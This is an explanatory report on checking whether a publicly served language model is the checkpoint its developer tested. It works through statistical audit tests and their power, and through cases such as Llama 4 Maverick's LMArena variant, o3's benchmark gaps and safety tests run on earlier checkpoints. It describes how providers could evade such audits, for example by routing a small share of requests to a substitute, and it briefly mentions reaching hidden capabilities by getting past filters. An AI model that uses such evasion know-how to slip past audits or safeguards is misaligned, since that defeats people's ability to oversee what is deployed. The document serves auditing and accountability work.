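# Checking Whether a Released Language Model Is the One Its Developer Tested

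## Checkpoints, releases and what developers claim about them

Developers normally publish test results when they release a language model. Some are benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. Others come from safety tests, which measure, for instance, how often the model helps with a harmful request. These results describe one version of the model, and the public may get another. In April 2025, for example, Meta advertised its Llama 4 release with a leaderboard score that a different, chat-tuned version had earned. Outsiders can seldom check directly which version they are using, because most leading developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers only send questions and read answers. Researchers in model auditing try to identify the model from those answers.

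### Weights, tokens and sampling

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program that combines them, so anyone who copies both has copied the model. The program handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples the next token (picks it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

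Because of sampling, the same weights can give different answers to the same question. How different depends partly on a setting, the temperature *T*. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *z_i*, the probability of that token is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. As *T* approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1 and the randomness disappears. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Llama 4 at temperature 0 produced the same 16-bit string in all 80 draws.

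Some services also report the log probability of each token they return, which is the logarithm of the token's probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69. Adding the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the log probability of the whole answer. Auditors value these numbers because they could otherwise only estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times.

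### One training effort, many checkpoints

Developers save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved set is called a checkpoint, or at some companies a snapshot. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company pre-trained that model on a broad range of data, then did "targeted mid-training" to improve specific knowledge and capabilities, and finally post-trained it. (A system card or model card is the document in which a developer reports its tests.) Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not behave much like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by giving it example answers to imitate and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name.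 Two checkpoints that share a base model can therefore behave quite differently.

Training also branches into different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which exists alongside the version meant for release. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots.

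Developers may use test results to choose which checkpoint to release. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, inferred from an earlier Anthropic card that the company runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to steer training, and releases a checkpoint once it passes enough of them. If so, passing is a condition of release, and the released checkpoint's good results are weaker evidence of good behaviour than they seem. This weakness in the tests would remain even if the developer served exactly the checkpoint it had tested.

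### From the last training run to a public endpoint

A provider makes a model available to the public by loading the weights onto its servers and opening an endpoint, a network address at which it serves a named model. Many companies can act as providers if the developer publishes the weights, but a developer that keeps them secret usually runs the service itself.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, 2026, is an example of a model with secret weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested for disallowed content "on the model without system-level safeguards". The public service adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates text and can stop an answer. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output. The company plotted results as a curve over reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning the model does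 before it answers, so there is no single score to check the released model against.

Four weeks later OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT. Its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July version, so two versions were in service under one name. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests for the August release on "near-final, representative checkpoints", and stated that it did no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the launch, which does not rule out training with other aims. It measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use happens, and capability at the highest. It did not run its tests of AI self-improvement on the August version, saying that this version had shown similar capabilities to the July one in other areas. Where it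 tested both versions, the results differed slightly. On a protein-binding task, for example, Sol's success rate was 7.6% in July and 5.27% in August.

OpenAI disclosed all of this, and a patient reader can tell which number belongs to which version. Someone who knows only the product name cannot. Across the industry, the tested and the served version can part at these points:

- The developer may train further after the tests. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests for Gemini 3 Pro on "a similar earlier version", according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Finding no material change in capability, it did only limited extra testing on the final one. All results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a "near-final release checkpoint". For Grok 4.20, xAI reported its own results on the deployed checkpoint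 unless otherwise stated, but gave outside testers an early snapshot.
- The provider may quantize the weights, which means storing them or computing with them at lower numerical precision, say 8 bits per number instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, and its outputs shift slightly.
- The provider may add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text. Safety instructions in the prompt on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests by Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic found. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had largely dealt with regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm by updating that prompt, and not the weights.
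- The service may run at a different reasoning effort or temperature from the one in the tests.
- Safety filters may block or interrupt answers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and the two products differ only in their safeguards.
- A router may pass a request to another model. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports that Claude Fable 5 hands flagged requests, for example about biology or cybersecurity, to the older Opus 4.8, and that by Anthropic's figures this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The user can see the switch.
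- The developer may later update the model and keep its name. The index of safety documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and then another to Luna dated October 29.

### Why the public might get something else

Substitution means serving a model other than the claimed one, whatever the motive. Many apparent substitutions are malfunctions. The research group Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty answers or cut them off before the limit they advertised. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the requested reasoning effort got lost between the intermediary OpenRouter and Amazon's service, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Differences in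 scores can also be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied only the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions that spread was not statistically significant.

Late fixes are another ordinary reason that a released model differs from the tested one. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests for o1 on a checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the final one, according to Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. A developer that finds a fault a week before launch has to ship the model with the fault, delay the launch to repeat the tests, or ship a repaired model with test results from a slightly older version. The last option can be defensible if the developer discloses that the results came from the older version.

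A released model may also differ from the tested one for less innocent, financial reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can save on hardware by quietly replacing a model of 405 billion weights with one of 70 billion, or with a quantized copy. It may also divert requests to a less busy variant when demand peaks, perhaps without meaning any harm. Cai and colleagues had hosting companies in mind, but a developer that runs its own service pays for hardware too. Unlike most hosts, a developer also publishes scores for its own models, so it can gain by testing a checkpoint that scores well and releasing one that is cheaper or more pleasant to use.

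### Three claims to check

An audit might check any of three claims:

1. The published benchmark scores belong to the model that the public can use.
2. The developer ran its safety tests on that model.
3. The service still runs that model today.

Developers rarely state that the model they release is the one that produced the published scores, but readers assume it when they see a score next to a product name. The scores listed for a product can also change. When OpenAI lists older models for comparison, it uses scores from recent snapshots and warns that these may differ slightly from the figures published earlier.

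The claim about safety tests has legal weight. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework commits the company to evaluating the models it covers before deployment, but that wording alone does not settle how close the tested checkpoint must be to the deployed one. Some outside monitors track how closely the two match. One entry in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the final rounds of safety tests used the same version that the developer released.

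A check on launch day can't show whether the service still runs the tested model a month later, and developers reserve the right to make changes. Google, for instance, states in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it may update the card with new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised".

### What an outsider sees

An endpoint returns text and a model name. The provider writes that name itself, and nothing ties it to a particular set of weights. Some endpoints also return log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, Cohere returned them for a single token, and Anthropic did not return them. Several large providers removed or restricted one feature of these services after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full token scores.

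Outsiders cannot see the weights, the checkpoint's identity, the numerical precision or any routing, and they usually cannot see the system prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes customers and outside auditors as typically working through a fixed interface, with no control over sampling and no access to internal logs. Asking the model what it is does not help much. When Cai and colleagues asked open models for details such as their size or precision, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded, and a system prompt that gave the model a false name usually overrode its trained identity.

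An auditor can at least run a copy of openly published weights and compare. If the weights are secret, the auditor needs another reference, such as answers that a trusted party recorded during pre-release testing.

### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

Since answers vary by chance, an auditor has to decide how much difference is too much. Auditors usually start with a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong, and reject it only if the data fit it badly. Cai and colleagues write this hypothesis as *P*_actual(*y*|*x*) = *P*_spec(*y*|*x*), meaning that for every prompt *x* that users might send, the endpoint gives each answer *y* with the same probability as the specified model.

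Suppose that in pre-release testing, the model answered "heads" half the time when told to flip a coin. An auditor sends the same request to the public endpoint 100 times and will raise an alarm if "heads" comes up 40 times or fewer, or 60 times or more. If the endpoint runs the tested model, there is still about a 5.7% chance of an alarm, which is called the false alarm rate. If the endpoint runs a substitute that answers "heads" 70% of the time, the chance of an alarm, called the test's power against that substitute, is about 99%.

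Suppose the provider sends only one request in ten, chosen at random, to the substitute. The overall share of "heads" becomes 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%, and the test's power falls to about 8%, barely above the false alarm rate. The auditor would need roughly 4,900 requests to reach 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate. A quantized copy that moved the share from 50% to 52% would be just as hard to detect. A test that finds no difference therefore means little unless its power is known.

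Real audits use many prompts and finer comparisons, and they face a difficulty that the coin example leaves out. If an honest provider changes the temperature or the system prompt, the answers change, and the null hypothesis as written above is false although the weights are the same. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes several existing tests on this point because they compare the service with the claimed model in one reference configuration, so an honest change of deployment looks like a substitution. An auditor can widen the tolerance to allow for such changes, but this reduces the test's power. In *API-TAIL* (2026), rival tests whose thresholds allowed for a range of legitimate configurations had no power, at 200 requests, to detect a provider that substituted one answer in ten.

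## Cases in which the tested and the released model differed

Nobody ran a statistical test of this kind in the best-known cases. In most of them, the developer had mentioned the difference somewhere, or someone repeated a benchmark on the released model and got a lower score. With benchmarks, the worry is that the tested model was better than the released one, while with safety tests it is usually that the developer tested a weaker checkpoint than the one it released and so missed something dangerous.

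### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two models with public weights, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on April 5, 2025. In its launch statement, reposted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It calculates each model's rating from these votes. Maverick's rating put it in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

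The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the conventional scale, if models A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 20 points above should win about 53%. Small rating differences therefore mean little to a user, although they can move a model several places up or down the table.

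Meta never released the version of Maverick that scored 1417 on LMArena. Meta wrote in the fine print of its launch materials that it had given LMArena a version "optimized for conversationality", as the news site TechCrunch first reported. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* mentions several posts on X by users who had noticed on their own that the downloadable Maverick behaved differently from the one on LMArena.

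Two days after the release, LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena corrected statistically for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth.

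LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. Many models in that part of the table have nearly the same rating, so the fall of thirty places exaggerates the difference. The Decoder also pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, so the ranking was a poor guide to which model people would find useful. Still, developers choosing a model had seen a score for a version they could not get. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him.

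Meta did not dispute any of this. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also did well on LMArena. Meta did deny a separate and more serious accusation, that it had trained the models on benchmark questions. That rumor started with an anonymous writer who claimed to have resigned over Llama 4 and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the accusation "simply not true" and said that results were uneven because the companies hosting the models needed several days to set them up properly.

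Some evidence suggests that early low scores had innocent causes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis changed its scoring to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50. These changes don't establish whether Meta trained on test questions, and the rumor that it did came with no evidence that outsiders could check.

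In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If that is right, the LMArena score was not the only one that came from a special version. LeCun was in a position to hear about this but was not a close witness. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving after disagreements about the company's direction. But he also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization, which would be strange if nothing had happened.

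Meta disclosed the Maverick substitution in small print, and LeCun, a senior insider, later admitted that the aim was better numbers. Training on test questions remains an allegation, which Meta denies. LeCun's remark does not support it, since using a special model for a benchmark is different from training on the benchmark's questions.

According to The Verge, Meta had not broken an explicit rule. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, promised to tighten its policy and has since added such a rule. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the version dated April 30, 2026, requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. The developer must also announce publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of the score. If the two versions turn out to differ,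 Arena removes the model until it can test the public one.

These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, since Meta had written that it was a different version. They would do less against a developer that swapped checkpoints and signed the confirmation anyway, because they include no method for comparing the tested and released models. They also allow the developer to choose a system prompt for a public model's test, so the same weights could behave differently on Arena than elsewhere. An undated version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes the written confirmation but not the sentence about system prompts.

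### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had tried many other versions on LMArena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and counted the unreleased models competing under code names. They attributed 27 to Meta, all of them in March, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The developers could see how each variant performed and did not have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and write that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals.

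The statistical objection is that a developer who picks the best of many scores will usually pick one that chance has raised. Suppose a developer submits *N* variants, and each gets a measured rating equal to its true rating plus some error from the limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues model the published rating as the largest of the *N* measured ratings. Its expected value is higher than that of any single measurement, provided that the measurements vary and *N* is at least 2.

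Picking the highest-scoring of several variants can inflate the score even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If that range is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 draws from a bell curve is typically about two standard errors above the mean.

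Real variants also differ in quality, which adds to the advantage. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The two scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect and the suggestion of favoritism. LMArena points out that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. However, Singh and colleagues' argument depends on such noise. LMArena has a stronger objection to their computer simulation, in which private testing raised the best score by a large amount. It says they chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily and that this choice determines the result. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points from 10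 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks toward zero as people vote on the released model.

LMArena also denied keeping private testing secret or reserving it for large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories in their data and inferred that only some developers knew they could submit several variants. They themselves had learned of the practice in conversations with LMArena's organizers in November 2024.

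The two sides agree that the private tests took place but disagree about how much a developer gains from them. LMArena is probably right that luck accounts for only a small part of a rating after thousands of fresh votes. But those votes correct the score only if they go to the model that people can use. LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, but this defense holds only if the developer then releases that model. Meta advertised the rating of one Maverick variant and released another. Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one behind the developer's public endpoint.

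LMArena responded with a modest change, marking a model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. Under the 2026 rules, every score from anonymous testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, about four months before the public could use it. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation had tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that most people find easy and that earlier language models had mostly failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, on 100 tasks that were not public, the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing. A later estimate, based on the prices of another OpenAI model,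 put the cost at about $26 a task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one.

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize repeated its tests on the released model and published the results six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, but even seven more correct answers would have left it far below o3-preview's 76%.

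At high effort, the released model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. The tasks that came back first tended to be easier, so the 37 were not a fair sample, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard for that reason. The 82% is therefore not good evidence that the released model was nearly as good as the preview.

From what OpenAI told it, ARC Prize listed several differences between the two models:

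- The released o3 was a different model, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and for use in products.
- It could process images, whereas the preview handled only text.
- OpenAI did not offer the amount of computing that the preview had used. All the released settings were smaller, ARC Prize wrote on X.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice tasks for ARC-AGI-1. It had not trained the released model on them directly, although some of the material had probably reached it anyway, since it is widely available.

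Each of these differences could lower the score, and nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. In December, ARC Prize noted that it had not tested a version without the training on practice tasks, so the effect of that training was unknown from the start. The computing budget clearly matters, since the preview scored 12 points higher with a larger one. If the model is also different, the budget cannot be the whole explanation, but the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects.

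The second discrepancy concerned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved around 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on April 18, and that the model scored about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three possible reasons from Epoch AI for the lower score. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, meaning the software around a model that lets it use tools or make several attempts. It might have given the model more computing time. Or it might have used a different set of problems, since the collection had 180 in November 2024 and 290 in the version Epoch AI used.

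Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap of 15 percentage points is about four times the standard error for sets of 180 and 290 problems. If the newer set contained the older one, the change of problems cannot explain the gap alone either. The tested model solved 45 of the original 180 problems (25%). The released model solved 29 of 290 (10%), so it would have solved at most 29 of the original 180. The two runs must then also have differed in the model, the scaffold or the computing time.

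OpenAI had published two figures for o3 in December, and the lower one matched what Epoch AI measured. BusinessGhana concludes that the company had not exactly lied. Still, no customer could reproduce the headline figure. Readers had another reason to be uneasy about it, because OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and owned its content. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about that involvement. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that anyone misreported a score.

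When OpenAI released the second o3 model, it admitted that the model differed from the first. The confusion comes mainly from the shared name. ARC Prize's headline in December called the tested system simply "OpenAI o3", and in April OpenAI began selling a different model as o3. Anyone who remembered the name and the December score would have attributed that score to the wrong model.

### The launch figures for GPT-6 Astra

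OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on the afternoon of September 3, 2026, then withdrew the announcement and republished it with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the journalist Emily Forlini compared copies that a web archive had saved during the day and found that some figures changed and then changed back. The table shows the figures that changed most and Astra's mathematics score, which stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest at the time.

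| Test | Model | First version, 2:23 p.m. | Around 5:20 p.m. | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

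For a few hours, the page showed Astra leading Anthropic's model in mathematics by almost 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the first version. Other changes were unfavorable to OpenAI. Two Anthropic models gained one to two points on a health benchmark, and a higher ExploitBench score for Sol, Astra's predecessor, made Astra's improvement in cybersecurity look smaller.

The ExploitBench figure matters most here. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that was not commercially available for Sol. A customer who repeated the test on Sol could not have reached the published score, even with the same weights. The page carried a disclaimer in small print that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", but a reader would normally take this to mean any effort level on sale.

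The software around the model made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from ARC Prize. An advance copy of the announcement listed Astra's score as 98.6%, and the published page listed it as 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with an especially powerful harness, or scaffold, and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. The lower score was still higher than any other public model's.

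OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance people could get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes, since checkpoints and settings often change in the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. They said developers might repeat a test under different conditions and keep the result that looks best. They also noted that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so an outsider could not judge whether 2% or 4.2% was the better estimate.

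OpenAI first blamed the page's withdrawal on a bug in its publishing software, then on an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

No one has shown that OpenAI tested one Astra and released another. The changes to the numbers are documented, as is OpenAI's acknowledgment that the Sol figure came from a setting customers could not buy. The claim that OpenAI picked its numbers for marketing is an allegation, and the revisions that favored its competitor are evidence against that claim.

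### Safety tests on earlier checkpoints

In December 2024, readers of the system card for OpenAI's o1 noticed that the model did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several of the company's own tests. The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to spoil the model. Roon said that the tests had used an older checkpoint, but was "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated this more clearly.

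thezvi, who had already drafted a long analysis of the card before discovering this, objected that it carried the name o1 and gave readers no warning. On December 11 the blogger asked OpenAI which results belonged to the released model, and two days later had received no substantive answer. The o1 card as it now stands distinguishes a near-final checkpoint from the release version.

Roon's defense was that safety tests serve mainly to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do. thezvi replied that certification needs an upper bound on the model's abilities, and that testing a weaker checkpoint provides only a lower bound. OpenAI had written in the card that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out more abilities.

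If a checkpoint scores far below a worrying level, a slightly better successor is probably safe too, but a score just below that level is little evidence about the successor. OpenAI had rated o1 as a low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously, and as a medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. thezvi suspected that the true rating was medium in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. On that view, relying on tests of an earlier checkpoint did no harm with o1, and the danger was that OpenAI would do it again with a model closer to a worrying level.

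thezvi had a second complaint, about o1 pro. OpenAI sold this more capable version of o1 to subscribers of its most expensive plan from the same month, without a system card of its own. A developer can argue that a "Pro" product needs no separate tests if it uses the same weights and merely spends more computing time on each answer. The o3 preview shows why this is not quite enough, since extra computing raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 76% to 88%. A model that stays below a danger threshold on an ordinary budget could cross it on a larger one.

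OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports results from two versions of the model, a near-final checkpoint and the launched model. The near-final checkpoint was used for two persuasion tests with human participants and for red-teaming, in which outside experts tried to provoke harmful behavior. All the other results come from the launched model. OpenAI judged that the earlier findings remained valid because both versions had the same base model and the later post-training had brought only "small incremental" improvements.

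This disclosure is adequate, but the reasoning behind it is somewhat doubtful. Maverick's experimental and public versions presumably shared a base model too, and differences in post-training were enough to separate second place from 32nd. OpenAI's changes to o3-mini may have been much smaller, but readers have to trust OpenAI on this because the card doesn't include a measurement of how much the two checkpoints' answers differed.

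In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on the wider practice, drawing on people involved in OpenAI's testing. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3. A former member of the technical staff called it bad practice to test checkpoints still in development. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests.

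The same article described a larger mismatch. OpenAI had committed to training models further on dangerous material to test how much they could help a determined misuser. According to the *Financial Times*, it had done this only with older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gives such a result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models. The tested and released models therefore belonged to different generations, rather than being neighboring checkpoints. The Decoder adds that it is unclear how o1 or o3-mini would have done.

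OpenAI does not dispute the report that it tested earlier checkpoints. Its claim that they were nearly identical to the released model may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check it. People who had seen the process from inside, most of them anonymous, said this made testing unsafe, but that remains their opinion.

Outside testers face the same problem with less information. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, had seven days of access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. For o3, OpenAI said it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates. An assessor with both can at least repeat a few important tests on the later version, if the schedule allows. The o1 system card did not make clear which version METR had tested, and thezvi could only assume from the high scores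 that it was the full o1. The practice of giving testers early versions has continued into 2026, when xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, though developers now state more often which version each result comes from.

### How the differences came to light

In almost every case the decisive evidence came from the developer, whether in a launch statement, a reply to a benchmark's organizers or an employee's post on X. Repeated tests then showed how much the difference mattered. Two exceptions are Forlini's archived pages and the count of private variants, which Singh and colleagues made from outside. Ordinary users noticed Maverick's unusual style within days, but they could easily compare the two versions because Meta had published the weights of one and LMArena was showing people the other's answers.

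Evidence of intent to deceive is rare. LeCun is the only senior insider to have said that a company used different models to get better numbers. Most of the other differences have ordinary explanations, such as late improvements, computing costs, and tests that began before the model was finished.

These cases are not a representative sample, however, because a developer that swapped checkpoints, wrote nothing about it and released a model with similar benchmark scores would not appear among them. They show that the tested and the released model can differ considerably, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens unnoticed.

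## What it means for two models to be the same

OpenAI defended testing unfinished checkpoints by saying they were nearly identical to the released models, but it was not clear which properties would have to match. Two models can have the same weights but give different answers, or have different weights but get the same score on every published test.

### Four standards

An auditor could hold a developer to any of these standards:

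1. Identical weights. Every number in the released checkpoint equals the corresponding number in the tested one.
2. Identical weights and serving setup. The numerical precision, sampling settings, system prompt, safety filters and routing match as well.
3. The same distribution of answers. For any prompt, the public service gives each possible answer with the same probability as the tested model, whatever weights lie behind it.
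4. The same published conclusion. The models may differ, but by too little to change what the developer reported, such as a score of about 80% or a rating below some danger threshold.

The strictest standard is that both the weights and the setup match, and a service that meets it should meet the others too. The other standards run only roughly from strict to loose. For example, a provider that keeps the weights but rewrites the system prompt meets the standard of identical weights, but not the looser standard of giving the same distribution of answers.

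For the claim that the published benchmark scores belong to the public model, the two models need only lead to the same conclusion. A customer who read 80% and gets 79.5% is no worse off, and OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra's changing figures that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. The auditor should decide how large a difference to tolerate before looking at the results.

If a developer claims that it ran its safety tests on the public model, the tested and public models must have identical weights. The weights may contain abilities that the public service hides, and someone may reach those abilities by getting past the filters or stealing the weights. Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching Claude Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by theft. If the developer's safety case also relies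 on the filters, the tested setup must match the public one too.

When customers who have built software on a service ask whether it still runs the same model, they want to know whether both the weights and the setup have stayed fixed. Outsiders can see neither, so in practice they can only compare the distribution of the service's answers with one recorded at launch.

### What a claim has to specify

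None of these standards can be applied until the developer's claim is specific enough. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a method for auditing companies that host open models, write the claim as

*C* = (*m*, *ν*, *q*, *φ*, *E*).

- *m* is the model family, such as Kimi K2.
- *ν* is the version, meaning one particular checkpoint.
- *q* is the numerical precision, including any quantization.
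- *φ* stands for the decoding and serving settings, such as the temperature.
- *E* is the behavior of the interface, such as the format in which the model asks to use a tool.

Wu and colleagues also extend the usual null hypothesis to require that the answer probabilities match in every time window, because a provider may switch between servers, number formats or routing rules during the day.

When a developer runs its own service, the notation needs separate places for the system prompt, the safety filters and the router. An auditor can only check what the developer has specified, and developers that keep their weights secret seldom publish the precision.

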